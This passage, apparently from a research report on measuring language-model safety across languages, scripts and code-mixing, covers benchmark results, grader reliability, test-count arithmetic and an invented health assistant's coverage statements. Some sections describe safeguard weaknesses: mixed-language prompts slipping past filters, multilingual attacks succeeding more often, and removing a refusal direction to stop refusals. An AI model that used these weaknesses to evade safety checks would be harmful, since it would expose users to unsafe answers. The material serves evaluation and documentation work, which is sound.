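| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7% | 63.4% | 61.9% | 61.2% |
| Sarvam-30B | 64.2% | 59.8% | 57.3% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4% | 56.2% | 54.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.6% | 51.5% | 50.6% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 3B | 37.2% | 24.8% | 22.1% | 19.7% |
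| Qwen3 14B | 29.5% | 34.7% | 34.0% | 33.8% |

Das and colleagues describe a severe decline as mixing increases. Most of that decline comes by the first level of mixing, 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 5.3 points between English and the 25% level, and another 2.2 by the 75% level. Even for Sarvam-30B, which its developer trained with a focus on Indian languages, more than half of the total decline came by the 25% level. Qwen3 14B did better on mixed text than on English. Adding three mixed examples to the prompt raised scores at every level but barely narrowed the gap between mixed text and English.

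Three other models, from two developers, have identical scores at every level to the first decimal place, which looks like a copying error. It doesn't affect the six models above, but it is a reason to treat the results with some care.

The levels are also less distinct than their names suggest. Das and colleagues use "CMI" for the share of eligible English words that they replaced. On average this was 25%, 29% and 36% at the three levels, and in the arithmetic problems it reached only 15% at the "75%" level, because numbers and names had to stay unchanged. The basic formula would also treat the levels differently, since a sentence with three-quarters of its words in Hindi has a CMI of 25, the same as one with a quarter in Hindi.

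Toxicity detection is the task closest to a safety test, and most models scored below 50% on it. Das and colleagues interpret this as a failure to detect harm in mixed language. But they explain in the appendix that they mixed only the label and the model's explanation, not the toxic text. (Their sample prompt does contain a Hindi insult with the English word "loser", so the procedure is not entirely clear.) Because about half of the texts are harmless, a score below 50% is no better than guessing. The cause may be the scoring, which requires an exact match with the expected label, so a model that recognised an insult but labelled it with a different word could lose the point. The published task scores also average the three levels of mixing, so we can't tell from them whether detection got worse with more mixing.

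### Where mixing mattered little

Mixing also had a smaller effect on the models' answers in the Bangla experiment. The models helped with 36.6% of harmful and severe requests in the mixed version, against 35.8% in Bangla script. Kabir and colleagues also grouped the mixed prompts by the share of words that software had replaced. In every group, the models' accuracy in labelling prompts was 1.5 to 2.0 points lower than for Bangla script. Whether the new words were English, Hindi or Urdu made little difference.

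Script is a likely reason for the contrast with Roman Urdu. The Bangla words stayed in Bangla script, so most of each prompt looked familiar. The filter that Kabir and colleagues trained only on Bangla script did badly on Latin letters but still had a macro-F1 of 76.3 on the mixture. The kind of message may matter too. A request for help with a crime usually contains an obvious word that is still recognizable after mixing, whereas someone who says he is only waiting may reveal the danger through a single phrase.

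*Going PLACES* (2026) tested safety filters on mixed-language prompts that people had written to attack image generators. One filter, ShieldGemma, flagged the English translations of 2.13% of the prompts but passed the mixed-language originals. It rated over 90% of the prompts safe in both forms, so it flagged fewer than 10% in English and passed more than a fifth of those in mixed form.

In another experiment, mixing languages let less harm through but caused other problems. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues trained a hate-speech filter on English and gave it 3,017 test posts in English, in a Tamil–English mixture and in Tamil. The filter could allow a post, flag it or send it to a human reviewer. They set its cut-offs using English posts only.

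| | English | Mixed | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts the filter allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Harmless posts it flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
| Posts it sent to a reviewer | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |

The filter treated about 27% of posts differently when the same content was in mixed form. One harmless post, saying that there is nothing bad about being a Muslim, was sent to a reviewer when written in English but flagged when written in the mixture. A developer who reported only the hateful posts that got through would conclude that mixing made the filter safer, even though Tamil speakers who mix in English would have harmless posts flagged. An entry for mixed text therefore needs a false-alarm rate, as an entry for a dialect does. These figures are a poor guide to current moderation systems, because the filter is a small model based on an older multilingual one and the mixed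 posts were written by software.

### Would "covered up to CMI 30" work?

*Harnessing Code Switching to Transcend the Linguistic Barrier* (2020) sets a cut-off on the index, counting a document as significantly mixed if its CMI is at least 40. That cut-off is for finding mixed documents, and missing a few does no harm. But in a safety claim, readers would take "covered up to CMI 30" as a promise that the assistant is safe below 30, and would infer that something changes above it.

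The evidence doesn't support that promise. In the Bangla experiment, accuracy hardly changed with the amount of mixing, and in Indi-RomCoM most of the loss came at the lowest level of mixing. If there is a boundary, these results suggest it lies between no mixing and a little mixing. A CMI limit of 30 would cover the suicidal message in the Roman Urdu experiment, which has a CMI of 8, even though it belongs to the category where every model did worst on mixed text.

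The limit would also be awkward to apply. An assistant that has to recognise when it leaves its operational design domain would need to label the language of every word in every message. A single English word in a three-word message gives a CMI of 33.3, so one word would be enough to move a very short message from covered to not covered.

A CMI limit would be even less useful in a claim about misuse. A prompt that mixes ten languages equally has a CMI of 90, and *Code Mixologist* (2026) reports that attacks succeed more often when they mix more languages, particularly ones with little digital text. A result for two languages up to CMI 30 provides no evidence about such prompts.

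To set a limit for ordinary use, evaluators would need bilingual writers to write the same requests unmixed and at several levels of mixing, all in one script. They would publish the CMI formula and their method of labelling words, then plot the failure rate against the CMI. Meeting the earlier objective of fewer than one failure in fifty would take 149 prompts without a failure in each band, or 745 prompts across five bands of ten points. Separating prompts with few switches from those with many doubles the total to 1,490, and testing Urdu sentences with English words separately from English sentences with Urdu words doubles it again to 2,980. These totals cover only one pair of languages and don't include harmless prompts.

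If failures rose sharply in one band, the developer could set the limit just below it, but if they stayed level, the claim would need no limit. Until someone has run that test, a developer can use the CMI to describe its prompts. An entry could read: "Urdu with English words, Latin letters, mixed within sentences: tested on prompts by writers from Lahore, CMI 5 to 35 (basic formula, words labelled by hand), switch-point fraction 10% to 60%." A reader could then see that the tests included messages like hers, and the developer would not be claiming that safety ends at a CMI of 35.

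## How far can tested languages speak for untested ones?

No testing programme can cover thousands of languages, so a developer who makes a broad claim has to infer most of it from the languages tested, and each inference needs a reason. The reason may be that the untested language shares a script with a tested one, belongs to the same family, or had about as much text in the training data. In some cases, the developer's only reason may be that the model did well in every language tested.

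### One test in ten languages

In the months before February 2025, Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint test with public bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They translated more than 6,000 prompts to test two models with the same requests in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. A full set had 251 jailbreaking prompts, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, but the Cantonese and Farsi tests used only part of it.

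*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports results for Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both now old, anonymously as Model A and Model B. Human annotators judged an answer acceptable if it was both relevant and safe. On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable, and results in the other languages stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of those in English.

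The detailed results don't support subtracting 15 points from the English result and claiming the remainder for every language. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8% for Model A and 14% for Model B. On jailbreaking, at least one model fell to about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. The two models differed by up to 31 points on the same type of harm in Kiswahili, so one model's drop in a language is a poor guide to another's.

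French shows how an average can hide differences between types of prompts. The overall gap between French and English was about one point for both models, but they did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points better in English on jailbreaking. A claim that French matches English would therefore hold on average but not for either of these types of prompts.

The Cantonese results also show that prompting a model in a language does not necessarily test its answers in that language. One model answered Cantonese prompts entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time, so most of the answers that annotators judged were not in Cantonese.

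### Equal rates, different failures

Prompts tested in both English and Cantonese were as likely to get an acceptable answer only in English as only in Cantonese. A model can therefore fail equally often in two languages but on different requests. Equal failure rates may be enough to support a claim about ordinary use, but an attacker who knows both languages can use the failures from both.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) measured how often a model's answers to the same prompt got the same safety label across twelve South Asian languages. Researchers wrote 500 prompts in English on subjects such as caste, religion and health, a quarter of them harmless, and native speakers translated them. Ten models answered every version, and GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 answers safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. A model's answers to a prompt got the same label in all twelve languages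 only 12.8% of the time.

That figure is less bad than it sounds, because it is hard for all twelve answers to get the same label. If each answer independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all twelve would match only about 12% of the time. The labels also overlap. GPT-4o's instructions included appropriate refusals under "safe" but also listed "refusal" as a separate label, so two equally harmless answers could count as a disagreement.

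By GPT-4o's labels, Grok-3 gave unsafe answers 0.98% of the time, or about 59 times in 6,000, so at least 441 of the 500 prompts got no unsafe answer from it in any language. Other models did much worse, including Qwen 1.5, a small older model that gave unsafe answers 49.5% of the time.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also stopped every answer at 200 tokens, so less of an answer fits in scripts that take more tokens per word. GPT-4o labelled at least one Kannada answer ambiguous because it was incomplete, and some of the extra ambiguity in Odia and Kannada may come from this limit. The 12.8% is good evidence that behaviour changes with language, but it doesn't measure how often the change is dangerous. For a claim about misuse, a better figure would be the share of harmful prompts that draw an unsafe answer in at least one language.

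### Script, family and training data

Languages are most commonly grouped by amount of training data. In *LinguaSafe*, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) sorted twelve languages into three tiers by how much text each has in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They scored each model's vulnerability in each language, with lower scores meaning safer. The score combines a multiple-choice test of recognising harmful content with a measure of unsafe answers to open prompts. The table shows the lowest and highest scores in each tier for three of the nine models tested.

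| Model | High-resource (5 languages) | Medium-resource (5) | Low-resource (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.1 (Vietnamese) to 23.5 (Chinese) | 5.9 (Thai) to 28.3 (Hungarian) | 24.0 (Bengali) to 26.6 (Malay) |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 (English) to 27.6 (Chinese) | 18.6 (Thai) to 30.5 (Hungarian) | 19.9 (Malay) to 24.5 (Bengali) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.1 (Vietnamese) to 39.5 (Russian) | 31.0 (Korean) to 38.7 (Thai) | 33.0 (Malay) to 47.0 (Bengali) |

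Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored nearly five times as high in Hungarian as in Thai, though both languages are in the same tier. A developer who used the Thai score to estimate the Hungarian one would have been badly wrong. The model's average scores in the high and medium tiers were almost the same (13.2 and 13.8).

Language family looks somewhat more useful. Three of the twelve languages, Czech, Russian and Serbian, are Slavic, and these three span the high and medium tiers. GPT-4o's scores in them lie within 3 points of each other and Llama's within 3.3, compared with ranges of 15 and 16 points across all twelve languages. Claude's Slavic scores vary more, from 7.9 in Serbian to 14.5 in Czech. The prompts differ between languages because Ning and colleagues combined translated, adapted and native material, so differences in the questions account for part of any gap.

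*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that safety training carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish, and that training in English alone did not make a model safe in other languages. But a model may still behave differently in related languages. In the *IndicSafe* results, Hindi and Marathi drew more safe answers than most of the other languages, while Punjabi, also related to Hindi, drew more refusals and ambiguous answers.

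A shared script alone seems to be a weak reason to apply a safety result from one language to another. Earlier research found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal activations, and that removing it stops the model refusing. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) compared that direction in English with its counterparts in Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, which all usually use Cyrillic. The Belarusian direction matched the English one closely, while the other two aligned with it only at different layers of the model. How well the model already refused in a language was a better guide than its script. But removing a direction sometimes changed behaviour a lot even when it barely resembled the English one, so inspecting a model's internals can't yet replace testing it.

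### Separating the causes

A higher failure rate in Swahili could mean that the model is weakly protected in Swahili, that Swahili is harder for every model, or that a translator garbled some prompts. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated these with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to measure pupils' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. They ran 61 configurations of models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek) on 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, ten times each, which produced 1.9 million answers. Their formula is:

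chance of a safe answer = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for one language.
- β is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
- γ is how much harder the language makes every prompt, for every model.
- τ is what remains: extra difficulty for one prompt in one language.
- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

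The function σ turns the total into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50% and 3 becomes 95%. Suppose α = 1, a model has θ = 4, and a prompt has β = 1. In English the total is 3, so the model answers safely 95% of the time. If Swahili has γ = 0.5, the rate falls to 92%. If this prompt also has τ = 2 in Swahili, the rate falls to 62%. The developer needs to look at that prompt before concluding anything about Swahili.

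Some of the largest values of τ came from mistranslation. In Bengali, "hot-wire a car" became "heat a car", a harmless request, so answers that graders counted as unsafe may have been reasonable. Native speakers found clear problems in 11% of the prompt pairs they checked in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in τ. Among 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values of τ, native speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to US Social Security numbers.

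Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English. These included all 16 Grok configurations, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Incomprehension doesn't explain the pattern, because correcting for answers that showed a misunderstanding changed the rates by less than one percentage point. The pattern also appeared in a second, separately built set of prompts. Developers and reviewers therefore can't assume that a model is safest in English.

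Zhang and colleagues then tested inference directly by hiding all the results for one language and predicting them from the others. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen safe answer above a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. The method averaged 0.875, ranging from 0.765 to 0.910 across languages. This is encouraging evidence that some information carries over, since knowing which models are safer and which prompts are harder helps predict results in an untested language.

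But AUC measures how well the predictions rank prompts, not whether the predicted failure rates are accurate. If every prompt failed twice as often in the hidden language as predicted, the AUC would be the same. A coverage statement usually gives a failure rate, such as fewer than one in fifty, and the developer needs some results in the language itself to support it.

### When the judge changes with the language

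These comparisons also depend on who or what grades the answers. *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (2023) compared automated judges with over 20,000 human judgments in eight languages. Automated judges can misread dialects, and their agreement with humans varies between languages. In the joint test, the automated judge disagreed with humans in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages: 18.9% for Japanese, 15.0% for Telugu, 10.6% for Mandarin Chinese, and between 6% and 9% for Korean, French and Farsi.

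Judges failed most often in Japanese, even though it has far more digital text than Telugu, so a developer can't predict where judges will fail from the amount of data. The most common cause of failure was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful details, which the judge often accepted. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals unless they came at the start of the answer.

In Japanese, the judge's only errors were accepting answers that human annotators called unacceptable. Of one model's answers to 400 prompts, the judge called 41 unacceptable and the annotators called 81 unacceptable. For the other model, the counts were 11 and 30. A developer relying on the judge would have reported less than half the true number of failures across the two models.

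In the other studies, agreement was lower for some languages with little data. Zhang and colleagues had three models grade the same answers, and the models' agreement (kappa) was 0.80 in Korean, 0.78 in English and 0.66 in Javanese. In *IndicSafe*, agreement between GPT-4o and human annotators ranged from 0.69 in Hindi to 0.57 in Nepali. Inferring a Nepali score from Hindi therefore also requires assuming that the grader works as well in Nepali, and this evidence suggests it doesn't.

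### What 300 tests show

The calculation that gave 149 prompts for a limit of one failure in fifty works for any number n of independent tests with no failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 5% and solving for p, the failure rate, gives an upper limit of about 3/n. For 300 tests with no failures, the limit is about 1%. The joint test had 100 prompts on violent crime, so even a perfect score would leave a limit of about 3%. One failure in 300 tests raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

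Now suppose the developer wants that 1% limit for every combination of:

- ten languages
- three written forms (standard, casual and romanized)
- three levels of mixing with English
- five types of harm

That makes 10 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 450 cells, and 450 × 300 = 135,000 tests. The count is slightly too high, because French has no romanized form and English can't mix with itself. But it leaves out harmless prompts, and adding one for each harmful prompt would double it. If every cell had a true failure rate of exactly 1%, about 22 of the 450 would still pass with no failures by luck. To be 95% confident that no such cell passes, the developer would need roughly 900 tests in each, or about 400,000 in total.

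Computers can run that many tests. Zhang and colleagues collected 1.9 million answers, but from only 315 requests in ten languages. Repeating a question shows how consistent the model is but shows little about how it treats other questions, so the 300 tests in a cell have to use 300 different prompts. People who know the language then have to write or check those prompts and grade enough answers to find out how often the judge is wrong. Grading 135,000 answers by hand would take 4,500 hours at two minutes each.

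The limit is also looser when the judge misses harmful answers. If it catches only half of them, the upper limit on the true failure rate after 300 clean results is about 2% instead of 1%.

### Making do with fewer tests

Sampling by risk is the simplest way to reduce the number of tests. The developer could choose the 40 cells with the most users or the most serious harm and run 300 tests in each, then run 30 in each of the other 410. The total is 24,300 tests, less than a fifth of the full programme. The drawback is a limit of about 10% for each lightly tested cell, and the coverage statement should show that figure next to the cell. Tiers like the Frontier Model Forum's would be much clearer if they included such a number.

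Pooling combines similar cells into one result. It is reasonable when a test has shown that a difference hardly matters, as with the Bangla prompts whose results barely changed with the amount of mixing. It is dangerous when nobody has checked. Here is an invented test of 30 prompts in each of ten languages:

| | Prompts | Harmful answers | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine languages together | 270 | 0 | 0% |
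| The tenth language | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| All ten | 300 | 3 | 1% |

The developer could truthfully publish "1% across ten languages" even though speakers of the tenth would face a failure rate of 10%, with an upper limit of about 24%. All three failures were in that language. If failures fell at random, three would all land in the same language only about once in a hundred times. This pattern is not visible in the pooled figure, so a developer should sort the results by language before pooling them, which takes almost no effort.

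Caution is also needed when generalizing from one type of harm to another. Zhang and colleagues found that models that are safer on one type are generally safer on the others, but safety rates still differed between types. Models answered 97.8% of requests for personal information safely and 86.5% of those about child abuse.

Another way to reduce the number of tests is to cover every pair of attribute values instead of every full combination. Software testers do this on the assumption that most faults come from one setting or from two settings together. In the example, 50 cells are enough to include every pair at least once. The developer assigns one written form and one mixing level to each of the 50 combinations of language and harm type, rotating them so that each language is tested with every form and every level. At 300 tests per cell, that makes 15,000 tests, a ninth of the full number.

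This design will probably reveal a general weakness in the assistant's handling of romanized Telugu, but it has a good chance of missing a weakness that appears only in requests about violent crime written in romanized Telugu with heavy mixing, because 400 of the 450 cells get no tests. The results are therefore most useful for deciding where to look next, and they give little support to a claim about misuse.

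### What would justify an inferred entry

These calculations cover only the ten chosen languages. A prediction for an eleventh depends much more on how many languages were tested than on how many prompts were run. Suppose a developer hides each tested language in turn, predicts its failure rate from the other nine, and gets all ten predictions right to within two points. By the same formula, the method could still be off by more than two points for up to 26% of similar languages. Running 135,000 tests instead of 3,000 would not lower that figure. Getting it below 5% would take correct predictions for 59 languages, with no misses.

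Good predictions for some languages support predictions only for similar ones. Developers mostly test languages with plenty of text and available graders, so predicting the results well for ten of those gives little support for a prediction about Javanese. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, reports that safety training mainly helps languages that were well represented in pre-training. The languages held out to check the predictions should therefore include some with as little data as the untested languages the developer wants to draw conclusions about.

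The predictions also have to be based on results from the model that the claim is about, because Grok and GPT models behaved differently across the same ten languages. Language family can help in choosing which tested language to predict from, but neither a shared script nor a similar amount of data is enough by itself to justify the choice.

The best way to check a safety claim inferred from other languages is to run a small test in the language itself. If a model passes 30 prompts by native writers, the upper limit on its failure rate is still 10%, but the test would probably expose a severe problem. A model that fails on a fifth of requests would pass all 30 about once in 800 tries. The developer can make the test more sensitive by using prompts that the model only just handled in other languages, but the result would no longer estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. Harmless questions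 in the same language would show whether the model understands it well enough for its refusals to count as evidence of safety.

An entry for an inferred language could read: "Marathi, Devanagari script: inferred from Hindi. Predicted failure rate 1% to 3%. The same method was accurate to within two percentage points in all ten languages where we could check it. Spot check: 30 prompts by native writers, graded by two Marathi speakers, no failures." A reviewer could dispute any part of that entry. If a developer has only the Hindi result, the Marathi entry should say "not tested".

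## One assistant, four coverage statements

Mashwara (Urdu for "advice") is an invented health assistant, and all the figures about it below are invented. People in Pakistan, and Pakistanis in Britain, the Gulf and North America, text it questions about symptoms and medicines. Its developer tested version 1.3 in March 2026 and now has to write a coverage statement from the results.

Evaluators sent Mashwara three kinds of prompt. Risky questions come from people whom bad advice could hurt, such as a father who wants to give a baby half an adult's dose of paracetamol. Hostile requests ask for help in hurting someone, such as by secretly drugging a relative. Harmless questions, such as whether to take a vitamin tablet with food, test for needless refusals. The developer aims for Mashwara to give harmful answers to fewer than 2% of risky questions.

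| Prompts | Harmful answers to risky questions | Hostile requests it helped with | Harmless questions it refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 of 600 | 0 of 150 | 6 of 300 |
| Urdu, Arabic script | 5 of 600 | 1 of 150 | 12 of 300 |
| Urdu, Latin letters | 3 of 100 | 2 of 30 | 7 of 50 |
| Urdu mixed with English | no tests | no tests | no tests |

Doctors and nurses in Lahore wrote the English and Urdu prompts, half of each set formal and half casual. Software converted 180 of the Urdu prompts to Latin letters. Two bilingual doctors graded each of the 2,280 answers. At five minutes to write a prompt and two minutes for each doctor to grade an answer, writing and grading took about 327 hours, whichever coverage statement the developer writes.

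### A list of codes

> Safety tests, Mashwara 1.3, March 2026. English (en): 600 risky questions, 0.3% harmful answers. Urdu (ur): 700 risky questions, 1.1% harmful answers.

A regulator can see that nobody tested Punjabi, Pashto or Sindhi, which millions of Pakistanis speak. An auditor can ask for the 1,300 prompts and recount the failures. A woman in Karachi who types Urdu in Latin letters finds her language on the list, but only 100 of the 700 Urdu questions were in Latin letters, and the failure rate on those was 3%.

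Merging the scripts also hurts the developer. With 8 failures in 700 questions, the true failure rate for Urdu as a whole could be as high as 2.1% at 95% confidence, which misses the objective. The Arabic script alone meets it, with an upper limit of 1.7%. The list takes a few minutes to write, but the developer can't use it to claim coverage of the form of Urdu it tested best.

### Attributes and language tags

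> Unless noted otherwise, fluent adults in Lahore typed the prompts in March 2026, half in a formal and half in a casual register. The dialect is unspecified. In English as people write it in Pakistan (*en-PK*), the assistant gave harmful answers to 0.3% of 600 risky questions, with an upper limit of 1.0%. In Urdu in the Arabic script, with some medicine names in Latin letters (*ur-Arab-PK*), it gave harmful answers to 0.8% of 600 risky questions, with an upper limit of 1.7%. In Urdu converted by software from the Arabic script to Latin letters (*ur-Latn-t-ur-arab*), it gave harmful answers to 3.0% of 100 risky questions, with an upper limit of 7.6%.

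The woman in Karachi can now tell that nobody typed the romanized prompts by hand, and her nephew in Bradford can tell that the English came from Pakistan. An auditor can check the scripts with a program and ask two people to relabel a sample of prompts as formal or casual. Having two people label all 2,100 original prompts this way, at half a minute each, would add 35 hours of work.

The developer recorded the register of each question, so it can split the five failures in Arabic-script Urdu by register. Four came from the 300 casual questions and one from the 300 formal ones. The upper limits are 3.0% for casual Urdu and 1.6% for formal Urdu, so only formal Urdu meets the objective. But if both registers had the same failure rate, five failures would still split at least this unevenly more than a third of the time. A developer that divides its results this finely may end up with many entries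 that miss the objective only because each has too few tests. It seems better to keep one entry, print the two counts beside it, and put more casual questions in the next test.

These entries describe the tests but don't state what the safety claim covers. A regulator can't tell whether the claim excludes messages that mix Urdu with English or the developer has nothing to report about them.

### A specification of operating conditions

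To write this statement, the developer first needs to know how people write to Mashwara. It sorted 1,000 messages from a pilot in February, at about a minute each:

| Form | Share of pilot messages |
|---|---|
| English | 22% |
| Urdu, Arabic script | 14% |
| Urdu, Latin letters | 31% |
| Urdu mixed with English, Latin letters | 27% |
| Other languages | 6% |

> This safety claim covers English, and Urdu in the Arabic script. These Urdu messages may contain medicine names in Latin letters. People may also use Urdu in Latin letters to find a clinic, but not to ask about symptoms or medicines. The claim excludes every other variety and mixture, including any that this statement doesn't mention. Outside these limits, Mashwara gives the local emergency number and passes the message to a nurse. This statement uses ISO 639 Set 3 for languages and ISO 15924 for scripts.

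This is the easiest statement for a user to act on, because she learns what will happen if she writes in Latin letters. The exclusions are honest, but a regulator can compare the statement with the pilot and see that only 36% of messages fall in the included forms, so up to 64% would need a nurse. An auditor can send excluded messages and count how many Mashwara answers as usual. If Mashwara's detector missed one in twenty excluded messages, about 32 of every 1,000 messages would get medical advice despite being in a form the claim doesn't cover.

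"English" is the least precise word in the statement. Under the abstraction rule it covers the nephew in Bradford and people still learning English, though all the English prompts came from Lahore. The developer can't exclude British English, because software can't reliably recognise it in a short message. The developer therefore needs an argument for that part of the claim, but this format has no place to mark which parts rest on inference.

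The full specification would mean little to most patients. ISO allows end users and system specifiers to define an operational design domain in different levels of detail, provided that both do so objectively. Mashwara's users could get two sentences and the auditor the whole text, as long as both versions state the same limits. The short version should also be in Urdu, in both scripts, since the people it excludes mostly write in Latin letters.

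### A separate claim about misuse

> In tests with plainly worded hostile requests, Mashwara helped with 0 of 150 in English (upper limit 2.0%), 1 of 150 in Urdu in the Arabic script (upper limit 3.1%) and 2 of 30 in Urdu in Latin letters (upper limit about 20%). Nobody tried to get round the safeguards. This statement does not include a claim about hostile requests in varieties that the model understands but nobody tested with such requests, which are Hindi, Punjabi, Urdu mixed with English, and others not yet identified. In every language, a filter on Mashwara's answers blocks instructions for poisoning or secretly drugging a person, but nobody has tested the filter outside English and Urdu.

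This evidence supports only a weak claim. In the least protected form tested, Mashwara may help with as many as one in five hostile requests, and an attacker may find a worse form. The pooled figure, 3 of 330 or 0.9%, looks much better, but it doesn't measure the risk from someone who can choose the script.

Users can check almost none of this, so the auditor's work matters most here. The Frontier Model Forum warns that attackers may combine language, script, dialect, fluency and technical jargon in one request, and suggests testing such combinations as well as fluent prompts in one language. For Mashwara, that could mean testing prompts in broken Urdu, written in Latin letters and mixed with English pharmacy terms.

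Testing the floor with 20 requests in each of 59 randomly chosen languages would take 1,180 requests. Writing and grading them would take 177 hours, more than half the time the original evidence took, and the developer would still have to find speakers of all 59 languages.

### One statement with named fields

The developer can put the results and the promise in one table. "Upper limit" means the 95% limit on the rate of harmful answers.

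| Variety | Script | English words | Register | Tests | Harmful answers (upper limit) | Status | Date, version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, written in Pakistan | Latin | Not applicable | Formal and casual | 600 | 0.3% (1.0%) | Tested, covered | March 2026, 1.3 |
| English, written elsewhere | Latin | Not applicable | Any | 0 | No result | Inferred from English written in Pakistan | No test |
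| Urdu | Arabic | Medicine names only | Formal and casual | 600 | 0.8% (1.7%) | Tested, covered | March 2026, 1.3 |
| Urdu | Latin, spelling by software | Medicine names only | Formal and casual | 100 | 3.0% (7.6%) | Tested, excluded | March 2026, 1.3 |
| Urdu | Latin, as people type it | Medicine names only | Any | 0 | No result | Excluded | No test |
| Urdu mixed with English | Any | Any | Any | 0 | No result | Excluded | No test |
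| All others | Any | Any | Any | 0 | No result | Excluded | No test |

Four lines go under the table:

- Outside the covered varieties, Mashwara gives the local emergency number and clinic addresses, and passes medical questions to a nurse.
- It refused 2% of harmless questions in English, 4% in Arabic-script Urdu and 14% in Latin letters.
- 36% of pilot messages (February 2026) were in covered varieties.
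- This table is about ordinary use. The misuse claim is a separate document.

The status field records both what the developer did and what it promises. The developer tested software-romanized Urdu but left it outside the claim because the result missed the objective. No result from this test could have met the objective, because 100 questions are too few to show a rate below 2%.

The inferred entry is the weakest. The amount of training text is a poor guide to safety, so the developer would gain little by arguing that models are trained on far more British and American English than Pakistani English. A spot check of thirty questions by writers in Bradford would take about four and a half hours to write and grade.

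An auditor who regrades the 600 answers in Arabic-script Urdu could overturn that entry too. If the doctors had passed two harmful answers, the number of harmful answers would rise from five to seven and the upper limit from 1.7% to 2.2%. The Urdu claim would fail, leaving Mashwara covering only English.

### When the results or the users change

In June the developer collects 500 risky questions that patients typed in Latin letters, and finds four harmful answers. The rate of harmful answers is 0.8%, with an upper limit of 1.8%, so "Urdu, Latin, as people type it" moves from excluded to tested and covered. This raises the covered share of pilot messages from 36% to 67%.

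That verdict depends on keeping the new questions separate from the 100 that software romanized. Pooling the two sets would give 7 failures in 600 and an upper limit of 2.2%, which misses the objective. Separating them is reasonable because patients don't spell the way the software does. But it would be easy to make that choice after seeing the results, so a reviewer should ask whether the developer made it beforehand. The software entry should stay in the table with its three failures.

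In September, after a university campaign brings in many students, the developer sorts another 1,000 messages. Messages mixing Urdu and English have risen from 27% to 43%, while English has fallen to 18%, Arabic-script Urdu to 10%, and unmixed Urdu in Latin letters to 24%. No test result has changed, but the covered share has dropped from 67% to 52%. The developer has to correct that figure and has a clear reason to test mixed messages next.

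Users' wording can also change within an entry. If patients start asking about a new weight-loss injection by its street name, the March prompts won't contain the word, and a reader could suspect the gap only from the date. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to renew their tests on a schedule for a different reason, which is that test material leaks into training data.

When the developer releases Mashwara 1.4, every result in the table will still come from tests of 1.3, so each tested entry becomes an inference about 1.4 until someone reruns the test. Rerunning the March prompts would take only the 152 hours of grading.

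### Whether existing forms have these fields

Several forms for documenting models and tests already include some of these fields. The closest match for the language fields is the current version of the data statements that Bender and Friedman proposed in 2018. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, ask for a language tag and a prose description of every variety. They tell writers not to use "American English" to mean a standardised or regional form of it. They also want the document published in the dataset's own languages, which supports an Urdu version of Mashwara's statement. But a data statement describes a dataset, so it has no field for how a model performed on it.

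*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) starts from test results, with a public tool that combines descriptions of benchmarks with records of individual test runs. The languages field is compulsory, but it takes plain names and accepts "Multilingual". The field is also part of the benchmark description rather than the run record, so a developer who ran only the Urdu part of a multilingual test would need to record that elsewhere.

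The European Union's *Model Documentation Form* is for the general-purpose model underneath an assistant like Mashwara. The European Commission offers it with the Transparency chapter of its code of practice, which dates from 10 July 2025 according to *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA.

| Field | McMillan-Major and Bender | Reuel and colleagues | *Model Documentation Form* |
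|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | Tag and description | Language name | An example in a free-text box |
| Script | Within the tag | None | None |
| Mixing | None of its own | None | None |
| Register | Genre, audience, scripted or spontaneous | None | None |
| Number of tests | Size of the dataset | Optional | Size of the test data |
| Result and uncertainty | None | Score required, uncertainty optional | None |
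| Status | None | None | None |
| Date and version | Dataset and statement | Model required, test date optional | Model and form |

The EU form has a free-text box for describing the "scope and main characteristics" of the training, testing and validation data in about 200 words, with language, subject and geography as examples. The form lists the authorities as recipients of the answer, on request, but not firms that build on the model, so Mashwara's developer would not automatically receive it from the model's provider. The Open Data Institute's commentary *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* criticises the open text boxes and calls for future rules to make publication compulsory.

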